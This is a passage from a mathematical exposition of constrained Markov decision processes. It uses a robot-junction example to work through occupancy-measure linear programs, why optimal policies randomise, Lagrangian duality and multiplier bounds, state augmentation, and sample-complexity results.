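where $P_\pi(s' \mid s)$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under $\pi$. The true visit counts of $\pi$ satisfy the same equations, by the first direction. If $e(s)$ is the difference between the two solutions, then $e(s') = \gamma \sum_s P_\pi(s' \mid s)\,e(s)$. Taking absolute values and summing over $s'$ gives $\sum_s |e(s)| \le \gamma \sum_s |e(s)|$, which is possible for $\gamma < 1$ only if $e$ is zero everywhere. Hence $D$ is the true visit count of $\pi$, and $d$ is its occupancy measure.

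The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* uses essentially this argument to prove that memory is unnecessary. Any policy with memory has an occupancy measure, the formula turns that measure into a stationary policy, and the two policies have the same expected reward and costs.

The proof needs more care when $\gamma = 1$. Suppose the junction model also contained a charging bay that the robot can never reach and whose only action is to stay. Its flow equation would be $d = d$, which any number satisfies. If staying earned a reward, the linear program's objective could grow without limit by counting visits that never happen. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the equation becomes $d = 0.9\,d$, which only $d = 0$ satisfies. *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2020) uses undiscounted flow equations for policies that reach a goal state with probability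 one. In the original junction model, every episode ends after at most two decisions, so the equations determine the visit counts.

### The junction again

The robot never takes the same action twice in an episode, so each entry of its occupancy measure is a probability. Let $u = xy$ be the probability of running in the corridor, $v = x(1-y)$ that of walking there, and $w = 1-x$ that of taking the detour. The fourth entry, for entering the corridor, is $x$. The flow equation for the junction is $w + x = 1$ and the one for the corridor is $u + v = x$. Eliminating $x$ leaves

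$$\max\ 4u + 3v + w \quad \text{subject to} \quad u + v + w = 1,\quad u \le \tfrac14,\quad v \le \tfrac14,\quad u, v, w \ge 0.$$

Replacing $w$ by $1-u-v$ turns the objective into $1 + 3u + 2v$. Both coefficients are positive, so $u$ and $v$ should be as large as possible, which gives $u = v = 1/4$, $w = 1/2$ and a value of 2.25. As in the policy found earlier by algebra, the robot enters the corridor with probability $x = u + v = 1/2$ and, once there, runs with probability $y = u/(u+v) = 1/2$.

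In the $(x,y)$ square, the feasible policies form a region whose sides curve inwards and meet at the optimum. In the $(u,v)$ plane, the same policies fill a square with side $1/4$, and the optimum is its upper right corner. The curved sides become the straight edges $u = 1/4$ and $v = 1/4$.

### Averaging occupancies

The policies $(1/4, 1)$ and $(1/2, 1/2)$ are both feasible, but their entry-by-entry average has a collision cost of $9/32$, above the limit. Averaging their occupancies instead gives a feasible policy:

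| | $u$ | $v$ | $w$ | Policy $(x,y)$ | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 | (1/4, 1) | 1.75 |
| Second policy | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | (1/2, 1/2) | 2.25 |
| Average of occupancies | 1/4 | 1/8 | 5/8 | (3/8, 2/3) | 2 |

The new policy has a collision cost of $1/4$ and a delay cost of $1/8$, and its value is halfway between those of the other two policies.

Both methods of averaging give $x = 3/8$, but averaging the policies gives $y = 3/4$ and averaging the occupancies gives $y = 2/3$. The second policy enters the corridor twice as often as the first, so its behaviour there should count twice as much, which gives $y = \tfrac13 \cdot 1 + \tfrac23 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac23$. Averaging the policies gives them equal weight there. The same mistake caused the shortfall of $1/4$ in the unconstrained problem, where averaging the occupancies of $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ gives $x =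 1/2$, $y = 1$ and the full value of 2.5.

The average of several policies' occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of a mixture of those policies. The recovery formula therefore turns any mixture into a single stationary policy with the same expected reward and costs. Applying the formula requires the occupancy measures of the policies in the mixture, and a learner may have to estimate them.

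A problem has hidden convexity if it is nonconvex in its original variables but becomes convex after a change of variables. A finite CMDP has this property, with the occupancy measure $d$ as the new variable. *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Ying, Guo and colleagues, 2022) uses it for a wider class of problems, in which the objective may be any concave function of $d$ and the constraint any convex one. In one example, an agent imitates an expert by keeping its occupancy measure close to the expert's while staying within a cost limit. This problem is convex in $d$ but is not a linear program.

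Hidden convexity also explains how a learner at a poor policy could reach the optimum without breaking a limit. A straight line between two feasible occupancies stays feasible, and the value changes along it at a constant rate. Translated back into policies, the line is usually a curve. From $(1/4, 1)$ to $(1/2, 1/2)$ it is

$$x = \frac{1+t}{4}, \qquad y = \frac{1}{1+t}, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

Along this curve, $xy = 1/4$, so the robot follows the curved edge of the feasible set while its value rises steadily from 1.75 to 2.25.

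The translation can be discontinuous at a policy that never visits some state. The line from the permanent detour $(0,0)$ to $(1/2, 1/2)$ corresponds to $x = t/2$ with $y = 1/2$ for every positive $t$, so $y$ jumps from 0 to $1/2$ at the start. This jump doesn't change the reward or the costs, because the robot is not yet entering the corridor. But an algorithm that changes its policy in small steps cannot make it.

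### Why optimal policies randomise, and how much

Without cost limits, the occupancy measures of a finite discounted MDP fill a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum (2008), in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, recall that its corners are exactly the occupancy measures of the deterministic stationary policies. At the junction, the polytope is a triangle in the $(u,v)$ plane with corners at $(0,0)$ for always taking the detour, $(1,0)$ for always running, and $(0,1)$ for always walking. A linear function on a polytope attains its maximum at a corner, so an ordinary MDP has a deterministic optimal policy.

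Each cost limit can cut off part of the polytope and create new corners along the cut. The two limits at the junction reduce the triangle to the small square. Only one of the square's four corners, $(0,0)$, is also a corner of the triangle. The best corner, $(1/4, 1/4)$, lies strictly inside the triangle, so the robot has to randomise to reach it.

The number of limits also bounds the amount of randomisation. A corner of a region defined by linear equations in nonnegative variables has at most as many positive variables as there are equations. The linear program has $|S|$ flow equations, and each cost limit that holds exactly adds one more, so at most $|S| + m$ entries of $d$ are positive at a corner. If the policy visits every state, each state has at least one positive entry, which leaves at most $m$ for extra actions. If the policy never visits some states, their flow equations hold automatically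 and are not counted, and the policy can take any single action in those states.

*Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Feinberg and Shwartz, 1996) proves this bound for models that may have infinitely many states. If a problem with $M$ constraints has a feasible policy, some optimal stationary policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic one. At the junction, a deterministic policy uses two actions, one in each state. The optimal policy uses all four, and two extra actions is the most the bound allows with two constraints.

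The bound does not grow with the number of states. A warehouse robot with two cost limits and 10,000 states has an optimal policy that is deterministic in at least 9,998 of those states. Other optimal policies may randomise in more states if several occupancies tie for the best value. The simplex method returns a corner, where the bound holds, but other solvers may return a point between corners.

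The bound limits the number of additional actions, not how often the policy randomises. A stationary policy that randomises in a state must do so on every visit, possibly forever. Feinberg and Shwartz therefore also construct an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic from some step onward. Before that step, it may randomise and depend on the time, but randomisation adds at most $M$ actions in total.

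An operator can also do all the randomising at the start of the episode, by drawing one deterministic policy and following it throughout. With $K$ constraints, Denardo and colleagues show that some mixture of at most $K+1$ deterministic policies is optimal, and that one can order these policies so that each differs from the next in only one state. In the junction example, the mixture always walks with probability $1/4$, always runs with probability $1/4$ and always takes the detour with probability $1/2$. The first two policies differ only in the corridor, and the last two differ only at the junction, provided the detour policy would run if it were in the corridor. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) repeats the known result that forbidding randomisation altogether makes the general problem NP-hard.

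### Why the starting distribution matters

In an ordinary MDP, the best action in a state is the one with the highest expected return from there, however the agent reached that state. In a constrained MDP, the cost limit applies to the average over whole episodes, so more cost in one state leaves less for the others. The starting distribution affects how often the agent visits each state, and therefore how much of the limit each state uses.

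Suppose a fraction $\beta$ of the robot's episodes start inside the corridor and the rest at the junction. Without limits, the robot should always enter the corridor and always run, whatever $\beta$ is. With the limits, the flow equations become

$$w + e = 1 - \beta, \qquad u + v = \beta + e,$$

where $e$ is the probability that an episode starts at the junction and the robot then enters the corridor. The best occupancies are still $u = v = 1/4$ and $w = 1/2$ as long as $\beta \le 1/2$, so $e = 1/2 - \beta$ and the robot at the junction should enter with probability

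$$x = \frac{1/2 - \beta}{1 - \beta}.$$

This falls from $1/2$ at $\beta = 0$ to $1/3$ at $\beta = 1/4$ and to 0 at $\beta = 1/2$. No policy is feasible for $\beta > 1/2$. An operator who computes $x = y = 1/2$ for $\beta = 0$ and keeps that policy when $\beta$ rises to $1/4$ gets a collision cost of $5/16$, which is 25% above the limit.

The optimal value stays at 2.25 up to and including $\beta = 1/2$, although the policy that achieves it changes. At $\beta = 1/2$, only one occupancy measure satisfies both limits, and a small rounding error in the data can make the program infeasible. The blog post's claim that linear programming can check feasibility in polynomial time similarly requires the problem to be well-conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data do not change the answer much.

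The same post gives an example with only one constraint. An agent starts in the left of two states with probability $\beta$ and otherwise in the right. From the left it can stay or move right, and only the first step counts. Moving adds 1 to the reward but subtracts 1 from a second total, which must be at least 0 on average. Starting on the right adds 1 to both. For $\beta$ above $1/2$, the optimal policy stays on the left with probability $(2\beta - 1)/\beta$. This is $1/3$ at $\beta = 0.6$ and $8/9$ at $\beta = 0.9$, so no single stationary policy is optimal for both starting distributions.

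For the same reason, an optimal constrained policy need not satisfy Bellman's principle of optimality, which requires the rest of an optimal plan to be optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. Under the optimal policy, the robot enters the corridor in half of its episodes, but no policy that starts in the corridor can satisfy the original limits. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) reports that when the constraints apply to the expected frequencies of states and actions, even a problem with a unique optimal policy can violate the principle.

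No policy is optimal for all starting distributions, so an operator has to solve the CMDP again whenever the distribution changes. Tercan and Ozay (2025) point this out in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* and derive upper bounds on the optimal value under a new distribution, which help the operator decide whether a new solution is worth the effort. The tightest bound in their experiments uses the linear program's dual variables from the solution already computed, including a multiplier for each cost limit. At the junction, this bound is 2.25 for every $\beta$, which is exact whenever the problem is feasible. The bound does not show whether the installed policy still meets the limits. Checking this requires the costs of that policy under the new distribution.

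### What the method needs

The flow equations contain the transition probabilities, so the designer must know or estimate them to write the linear program. The solution is exact only for the model supplied. Suppose that one detour in ten leads into the corridor, but the designer's model omits this. The program still returns $x = y = 1/2$. The real robot then enters the corridor in 55 per cent of episodes rather than 50, and its collision cost is 0.275, above the permitted 0.25.

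A learner without a model needs data before it can use the linear program. *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) assumes a generative model, a simulator that returns a sample for any state and action on request. A physical robot can't sample this way because it has to reach a state before it can try an action there.

The number of states is the other obstacle. The linear program can be solved in time polynomial in the number of states, but that number can grow exponentially with the number of quantities that describe a state. A robot with ten sensors, each with ten possible readings, has ten billion states. With four actions, the program would have forty billion variables. Ying and colleagues therefore call direct optimisation over $d$ unscalable and adjust the parameters of a policy instead. This can require far fewer variables, but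 the problem is again nonconvex in those parameters.

With countably infinitely many states, the linear program has infinitely many variables. *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* develops finite approximations for this case. For continuous states and actions, Paternain and colleagues use the result that the set of occupancy measures is still convex, so the average of two occupancy measures still corresponds to a policy. However, the optimisation is infinite-dimensional, so a standard linear-programming solver cannot handle it directly.

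The recovery formula can also fail if the objective is a long-run average instead of a discounted or finite total. *Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming* finds that if the process can settle into one of several separate groups of states, the optimal policy in general has to randomise and change over time. The formula fails partly because long-run frequencies omit states the agent visits only at the beginning. If a robot chooses once between two buildings and then stays in the chosen one forever, that choice has a long-run frequency of zero, so dividing one frequency by another cannot recover it.

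## Lagrange multipliers and the zero duality gap

The linear program has one variable for every state-action pair, which is too many for most realistic problems. Lagrange multipliers lead to a much smaller problem, with one unknown per cost limit. Each multiplier adds to the reward a penalty for every unit of cost above the limit, or an equal bonus for every unit below it. With the right multipliers, the best total that any policy can achieve equals the constrained optimum, even though the problem is nonconvex in the policy. But many policies may achieve this total, including some that break the limits.

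### The Lagrangian and the dual function

Give each cost limit a multiplier $\lambda_i \ge 0$. The Lagrangian is the reward value minus the weighted sum of the constraint excesses:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V_r(\pi) - \sum_{i=1}^m \lambda_i\,\bigl(V_{c_i}(\pi) - b_i\bigr).$$

The dual function is the highest Lagrangian that any policy achieves at given multipliers:

$$D(\lambda) = \max_\pi\ L(\pi,\lambda).$$

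For nonnegative multipliers, the Lagrangian of a feasible policy is at least as large as its reward value, because the policy exceeds no limit. This applies to the best feasible policy, so $D(\lambda) \ge V^*$, where $V^*$ is the optimal value of the CMDP. This inequality, called weak duality, holds for any constrained maximisation, convex or not. The dual problem is to find the nonnegative multipliers that minimise the upper bound $D(\lambda)$, and the duality gap is the difference between that minimum and $V^*$.

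The duality gap is also the effect of move order in a game where an agent picks a policy to maximize the Lagrangian and an opponent picks the multipliers to minimize it. Suppose the agent moves first. If the policy is feasible, the opponent can do no better than set all the multipliers to zero, which leaves the reward value. If it is infeasible, the opponent can push the Lagrangian down without limit. The agent's best choice is therefore the constrained optimum, with value $V^*$. In the dual problem the opponent moves first, and a zero gap means that the resulting value is the same.

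Collecting terms shows how to compute the dual function:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \Bigl(r(s_t,a_t) - \sum_i \lambda_i\, c_i(s_t,a_t)\Bigr)\right] + \sum_i \lambda_i b_i .$$

The last sum does not depend on the policy, so for fixed multipliers the agent faces an ordinary MDP with reward $r - \sum_i \lambda_i c_i$. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) point out in *Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs with Provable Fast Global Convergence* that any algorithm for ordinary MDPs then applies. Bellman's principle, which can fail in the constrained problem, holds for this MDP.

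In a finite discounted model, for each choice of multipliers, some deterministic policy is optimal. The dual function is therefore the maximum of finitely many functions, one per deterministic policy, each linear in $\lambda$, so it is convex and piecewise linear. Paternain and colleagues stress that the dual problem is convex whether or not the original problem is. For a warehouse robot with 10,000 states and two cost limits, the dual problem has only two unknowns, but each evaluation of $D$ requires solving an MDP with 10,000 states.

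### The best prices at the junction

At the junction, let $\lambda_1$ be the price of a collision and $\lambda_2$ the price of a delay. Running now earns $4 - \lambda_1$, walking earns $3 - \lambda_2$ and the detour still earns 1. The robot takes whichever is highest, so

$$D(\lambda) = \max(4 - \lambda_1,\ 3 - \lambda_2,\ 1) + \frac{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2}{4}.$$

| $(\lambda_1, \lambda_2)$ | Running | Walking | Detour | $D(\lambda)$ |
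|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| (3, 3) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| (3, 2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.25 |
| (4, 3) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.75 |

The smallest bound is 2.25, at $(3,2)$, which equals the optimal value. No other multipliers give a smaller bound, because the largest of three numbers is at least as large as any weighted average of them. With weights $1/4$, $1/4$ and $1/2$, the average is $9/4 - (\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)/4$, so $D(\lambda) \ge 9/4$ everywhere. Equality requires the three numbers to be equal, which happens only at $(3,2)$. The weights are the probabilities with which the optimal policy runs, walks and takes the detour.

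The duality gap isn't always zero. Suppose the robot is limited to deterministic policies, so that its best feasible value is 1. The dual function stays the same, because a deterministic policy already achieves the maximum for every $\lambda$. The lowest upper bound is therefore still 2.25, which leaves a gap of 1.25.

### Why the gap is zero

Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is zero for discounted problems with continuous states and actions if the rewards are bounded and Slater's condition holds. They write the constraints as lower limits on several rewards, but the version of their argument below uses upper limits on costs.

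Because rewards and costs are bounded and discounted, every value is finite. The sum over time and the average over trajectories can also be swapped, so each value is linear in the occupancy measure even when the states are continuous.

Slater's condition requires some policy to satisfy every constraint strictly. At the junction, the permanent detour does this because it leaves the full $1/4$ of each limit unused.

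The proof also requires the occupancy measures to form a convex set, which the paper takes from a 1988 result by Vivek Borkar. The set is convex if every randomised policy is available, but convexity can fail if the policy class contains only those a small neural network can represent.

Let $F(b)$ be the optimal value as a function of the limits $b = (b_1, \dots, b_m)$, with $F(b) = -\infty$ if no policy is feasible. Take two sets of limits, $b$ and $b'$, with optimal policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$. By convexity, some policy has an occupancy measure halfway between those of $\pi$ and $\pi'$. Its reward value and each of its costs are also halfway between theirs, so it is feasible for the limits halfway between $b$ and $b'$. The optimum at those limits is therefore at least the average of $F(b)$ and $F(b')$. The same argument works for any other weighted average, so $F$ is concave.

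The paper then cites a general theorem that Slater's condition and a concave $F$ imply a zero gap. A tangent plane shows why. Slater's condition means that the designer could tighten all the limits slightly and still have a feasible policy. At such a point, a concave function has a tangent plane with finite slopes $\lambda_i$ that lies on or above it:

$$F(b') \ \le\ F(b) + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(b'_i - b_i) \qquad \text{for all } b'.$$

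The slopes are nonnegative because loosening a limit never lowers the optimum. Take any policy $\pi$, feasible or not, and let $b'$ be its own expected costs. The policy is feasible for those limits, so its reward value is at most $F(b')$, and

$$V_r(\pi) \ \le\ V^* + \sum_i \lambda_i\,\bigl(V_{c_i}(\pi) - b_i\bigr).$$

Moving the sum to the left gives $L(\pi,\lambda) \le V^*$ for every policy $\pi$, so $D(\lambda) \le V^*$. Weak duality gives the opposite inequality, so $D(\lambda) = V^*$.

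The proof holds even though the problem is nonconvex in the policy, because it averages occupancy measures rather than policies entry by entry. The proof fails when the set of available occupancy measures is not convex. In the deterministic version of the junction, for instance, no available policy has an occupancy measure halfway between those of the detour and running.

For the original junction, $F(b_1,b_2)$ is the smallest of $1 + 3b_1 + 2b_2$, $3 + b_1$ and $4$. Near $(1/4,1/4)$ the first expression is the smallest, and its slopes are the multipliers 3 and 2. An optimal multiplier is therefore the rate at which the optimal value increases as its limit loosens. Raising the collision limit from 0.25 to 0.26 adds 0.03 to the value, and raising the delay limit by the same amount adds 0.02. If both limits were $1/2$, the first two expressions would tie, and every pair of multipliers on the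 segment from $(1,0)$ to $(3,2)$ would be optimal.

### What Slater's condition adds in a finite model

A finite model does not need Slater's condition for a zero gap. Every linear program has a dual program, and if the original has a finite optimum, the dual has an optimal solution with the same value. For the CMDP, the dual program is

$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{W,\ \lambda \ge 0}\quad & \sum_s \rho(s)\,W(s) + \sum_i \lambda_i b_i \\
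\text{subject to}\quad & W(s) \ge r(s,a) - \sum_i \lambda_i c_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,W(s') \quad \text{for every } s, a.
\end{aligned}$$

$W(s)$ corresponds to the flow equation of state $s$. For fixed $\lambda$, the smallest possible $W(s)$ is the highest total weighted reward from $s$ onwards in the ordinary MDP, and with these values the objective equals $D(\lambda)$. At the junction, $W$ is 1 in both states, $\lambda$ is $(3,2)$ and the objective is $1 + 5/4 = 2.25$.

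Liu and colleagues derive the zero gap from the linear program this way. Ding and colleagues call the proof standard and cite Altman's 1999 book and the paper by Paternain and colleagues for it. So the result for finite models predates its recent use in reinforcement learning.

Both groups still assume Slater's condition, because it keeps the optimal multipliers bounded. If both limits at the junction were 0, the detour would be the only feasible behaviour, and no policy would satisfy the constraints strictly. The dual function would be $\max(4 - \lambda_1, 3 - \lambda_2, 1)$. Its minimum, 1, equals the optimal value, so the gap would still be zero. But every pair with $\lambda_1 \ge 3$ and $\lambda_2 \ge 2$ would be optimal, so the set of optimal multipliers would be unbounded.

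With continuous actions, optimal multipliers may not exist without Slater's condition. Suppose a robot chooses a single speed $a$ between 0 and 1, receives a reward of $a$ and incurs a cost of $a^2$. If the cost limit is 0, it has to stand still, and its optimal value is 0. For $\lambda \ge 1/2$, the speed that maximizes the Lagrangian is $1/(2\lambda)$, so $D(\lambda) = 1/(4\lambda)$. This approaches 0 as $\lambda$ grows but never reaches it, so no multiplier is optimal.

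### How large the multipliers can be

Let $\bar\pi$ be a policy that stays at least $\xi > 0$ below every limit, and let $\lambda^*$ be optimal multipliers. Since the gap is zero, $V^*$ is the maximum of the Lagrangian at $\lambda^*$, so

$$V^* \ \ge\ L(\bar\pi,\lambda^*) \ \ge\ V_r(\bar\pi) + \xi \sum_i \lambda^*_i .$$

Rearranging gives

$$\sum_i \lambda^*_i \ \le\ \frac{V^* - V_r(\bar\pi)}{\xi}.$$

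Ding and colleagues prove this bound for one constraint, and Liu and colleagues prove it for several. The numerator is the reward lost by following the cautious policy instead of the optimal one, and the denominator is the slack the cautious policy leaves in the constraints. At the junction, the detour earns 1 and leaves slack $\xi = 1/4$, so the bound is $(2.25 - 1)/(1/4) = 5$. The optimal multipliers are 3 and 2, so their sum equals the bound.

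The bound depends on which cautious policy is used. If the robot enters the corridor in a fifth of its episodes and always runs there, it earns 1.6 but stays only 0.05 below the collision limit, and the bound becomes 13. The bound is exact for the detour because the detour maximises the Lagrangian at $(3,2)$ and is equally far below both limits.

Tightening the limits increases the multipliers in some problems but not in others. At the junction, they stay at $(3,2)$ as long as the two limits are equal and strictly between 0 and $1/2$. For the robot that chooses its speed, the optimal multiplier at limit $b$ is $1/(2\sqrt{b})$, which rises from 5 at $b = 0.01$ to 50 at $b = 0.0001$. Standing still leaves a slack of $\xi = b$, so the general bound is $1/\sqrt{b}$, twice the optimal multiplier.

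Algorithms that adjust the multipliers step by step often cap them at such a bound. Liu and colleagues object that this requires the designer to know $\xi$ in advance, and they propose an update that needs no cap.

The multipliers also determine how steep a penalty with a kink at each limit must be to enforce the limits. Suppose the designer subtracts $C$ times any excess over each limit, and subtracts nothing when the cost is within the limit. At the junction, any $C$ above 3 makes $x = y = 1/2$ the unique best policy, because an extra unit of collision cost raises the expected reward by only 3 and an extra unit of delay cost by only 2. This penalty depends on the expected cost over all episodes, so the robot could not receive it as a reward for each action, and it does not contradict the failure of fixed weights. Ding and colleagues use a related fact for one constraint. If $C$ is at least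 twice the optimal multiplier, and a policy's shortfall in reward plus $C$ times its excess is at most $\delta$, then its excess is at most $2\delta/C$.

### Every policy ties at the optimal multipliers

Even when the duality gap is zero, solving the ordinary MDP with the optimal multipliers in its reward may not determine which policy solves the constrained problem. At the junction, every policy has a Lagrangian of 2.25 at the optimal multipliers $(3,2)$, so all of them, even "always run", are optimal in the weighted MDP.

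Such a tie occurs in every finite CMDP that no deterministic policy solves. An optimal policy of the CMDP always maximises the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues state in a proposition. But the weighted MDP also has a deterministic maximiser, which by assumption does not solve the CMDP. These two maximisers have different occupancy measures, and because the Lagrangian is linear in the occupancy measure, every occupancy measure on the line segment between theirs also maximises it. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* therefore calls the shortcut through the optimal multipliers "seriously flawed".

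The post compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays each move with probability $1/3$, every strategy wins and loses equally often on average. If the opponent adapts, only the uniform strategy is still sure to break even on average. Likewise, at $x = y = 1/2$ both excesses are zero, so the Lagrangian is 2.25 whatever the multipliers. For "always run" the Lagrangian is $4 - \tfrac34\lambda_1 + \tfrac14\lambda_2$, which is also 2.25 at $(\lambda_1, \lambda_2) = (3,2)$ but falls to 1.5 if the collision multiplier $\lambda_1$ rises to 4.

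The constraints are needed to pick out an optimal policy from those that tie. A maximiser solves the CMDP if it is feasible and reaches every limit whose multiplier is positive. At the junction this means $xy = 1/4$ and $x(1-y) = 1/4$, and these two equations alone determine the policy.

Small errors in the multipliers make the problem worse, because a good estimate of the optimal value can then come with a very bad policy. At $(2.99, 2)$ the dual function is 2.2575, within 0.0075 of the optimum, but the only best policy is to run in every episode. At $(3, 1.99)$ the only best policy is to walk in every episode, and at $(3.01, 2.01)$ it is the permanent detour.

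The robot that chooses its speed does not have this problem. At a limit of 0.01, the optimal multiplier is 5, and the only speed that maximizes the reward minus 5 times the cost is 0.1, which is the constrained optimum. A small error in the multiplier causes only a small error in the speed, because the reward minus the weighted cost is a curve with a single peak there, whereas at the junction it is flat.

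In 2019, Paternain and colleagues concluded that constrained problems "can be solved exactly in the dual domain". However, their convergence theorem bounds the distance between the dual function and the optimal value, and does not directly bound the final policy's performance. Their experiment was also an easy test. An agent crossed a grid by a short, unsafe bridge or a longer, safe one, and had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99 per cent probability. The gap effectively vanished when a shortest-path algorithm solved each weighted problem exactly, and shrank more slowly when the agent took a single learning step instead. Always using the safe bridge is feasible and nearly optimal in this task, because the limit allows the unsafe bridge in only 1 per cent of episodes, so a tie between the two bridges in the weighted problem could do little harm.

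### Tasks that no weighted reward induces

Two years later, the same four researchers, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, published a monitoring task in which the tie does a great deal of harm. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, $R_1$ and $R_2$, and earns its main reward at $R_0$. From $R_0$ it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to $R_0$. With multipliers on the two requirements, each step earns 1 at $R_0$, $\lambda_1$ at $R_1$ and $\lambda_2$ at $R_2$, apart from a constant.

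If both multipliers are below 1, the agent does best by spending half its time at $R_0$, which leaves too little time for the two regions together. If the larger multiplier is above 1, the agent does best by staying in that region forever. In the remaining useful case, $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1$, every step earns the same reward and all policies tie. No choice of multipliers therefore makes the agent prefer the policies that do the task.

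They conclude that constrained reinforcement learning can solve problems that fixed weights cannot. No other reward that depends only on the current state and action would help, because every such reward has an optimal policy that is deterministic, and no deterministic policy does this task. However, the conclusion assumes that the policy sees only the original state.

### Adding the multipliers to the state

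The remedy that Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose is to let the agent see the current multipliers as part of its state. In training, the agent learns a policy $\pi(a \mid s, \lambda)$ that maximises the weighted reward for every $\lambda$ in some range. This is ordinary reinforcement learning with $m$ extra inputs. In operation, the agent follows the policy for a fixed number of steps, measures its average costs, and updates each multiplier:

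$$\lambda_i \ \leftarrow\ \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda_i + \eta\,(\text{average cost}_i - b_i)\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The price rises after the agent exceeds a limit and falls after it stays below. The updates continue for as long as the agent operates.

Suppose the junction robot updates its prices after every episode with $\eta = 0.1$, starting at $(3,2)$ and breaking the tie there by running:

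| Episode | $(\lambda_1, \lambda_2)$ | Running | Walking | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | Run |
| 2 | (3.075, 1.975) | 0.925 | 1.025 | 1 | Walk |
| 3 | (3.05, 2.05) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | Detour |
| 4 | (3.025, 2.025) | 0.975 | 0.975 | 1 | Detour |

After the fourth episode the multipliers return to $(3,2)$ and the cycle repeats. Each cycle has one collision, one delay and a total reward of $4 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 9$, so the averages per episode are $1/4$, $1/4$ and $9/4$, the same as under the optimal policy. The robot never randomises. The multipliers serve as its memory because they record how far its past costs are above or below the limits.

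Their theorem, which covers long-run averages, assumes that some policy satisfies every constraint by some margin, that the rewards are bounded, and that the average measured in each period is an unbiased estimate of the policy's true average. (A variant replaces the last assumption with sufficiently long periods.) Under these assumptions, the agent meets every requirement in the long run with probability one, and its expected average reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the optimum, where $\eta$ is the step size and $B$ bounds the difference between any step's reward and its requirement. A smaller step size tightens this bound but makes the multipliers respond more slowly.

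In a larger test, an agent moved around a square with four regions and had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in them. After a million training iterations, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. The test set the main reward to zero, so it shows that the method can satisfy constraints but not how much reward it earns while doing so.

The guarantee differs from that of a CMDP solution. Under $x = y = 1/2$, each episode has an expected collision cost of $1/4$. When the multipliers cycle, the first episode is certain to have a collision, and the cost limit holds only on average over many episodes. If the multipliers start at zero with the same step size, the robot runs and collides in each of its first 14 episodes before walking becomes more attractive. The agent also has to keep measuring its costs after deployment, which is impossible if, for example, only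 laboratory sensors can detect a near miss.

The paper describes state augmentation as necessary for such problems, but it isn't necessary when the model is finite and known to the designer, because the linear program then returns an optimal stationary policy with no memory. The paper also discusses averaging the policies that the multiplier updates produce, with the objection that an agent using a neural network would have to store every version of the network. The average must be a mixture of the policies, because averaging their action probabilities in each state can violate the constraints.

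### Is constrained learning any harder?

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues argue that constrained learning can be harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, even though the dual problem is convex with only $m$ unknowns and each evaluation only requires solving an ordinary MDP. Their reason is that the optimal multipliers may give no information about the optimal policy.

For a finite, known model, their objection has limited force, because the argument gives the correct optimal value and recovering a policy takes only modest extra work. At the junction, an operator who has stored "run", "walk" and "detour" can solve a tiny linear program to find three weights that sum to 1 and make both costs equal $1/4$. With $m$ limits, a mixture of $m+1$ deterministic policies is enough if the stored policies include the right ones.

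When the agent must learn the model from data, the number of samples it needs depends on whether small constraint violations are acceptable. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, study a learner that can query a simulator at any state and action. If the final policy may slightly exceed the limit, the learner needs about as many samples as in an ordinary MDP. The problem is "inherently more difficult" when the policy must stay within the limit, and they prove a lower bound on the number of samples any algorithm needs in that case.

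Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, extend this to a learner that has to reach a state before it can try an action there. Let episodes have $H$ steps, let $\varepsilon$ be the permitted loss of reward, and let $\zeta$ be the most room that any policy can leave under the limit. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the number of episodes that their algorithm needs is

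$$\frac{|S||A|H^3}{\varepsilon^2} \ \text{ if violations up to } \varepsilon \text{ are allowed}, \qquad \frac{|S||A|H^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2} \ \text{ if none is}.$$

The first expression matches the known lower bound for ordinary MDPs. The second is larger by a factor of $(H/\zeta)^2$. With episodes of 100 steps, this factor is 100 if the best possible margin below the limit is 10, and 10,000 if it is 1.

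The bound on the multipliers suggests where the factor comes from. To be sure of meeting the limit despite errors in its estimates, the learner must aim for a slightly lower one. Lowering the limit by $\Delta$ reduces the reward by at most about $\Delta H/\zeta$, since $H/\zeta$ bounds the multiplier when the reward per step is at most 1. To lose no more than $\varepsilon$, the learner can lower the limit by only about $\varepsilon\zeta/H$, so its cost estimates must be accurate to within that margin. The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the margin, which gives the factor $(H/\zeta)^2$.

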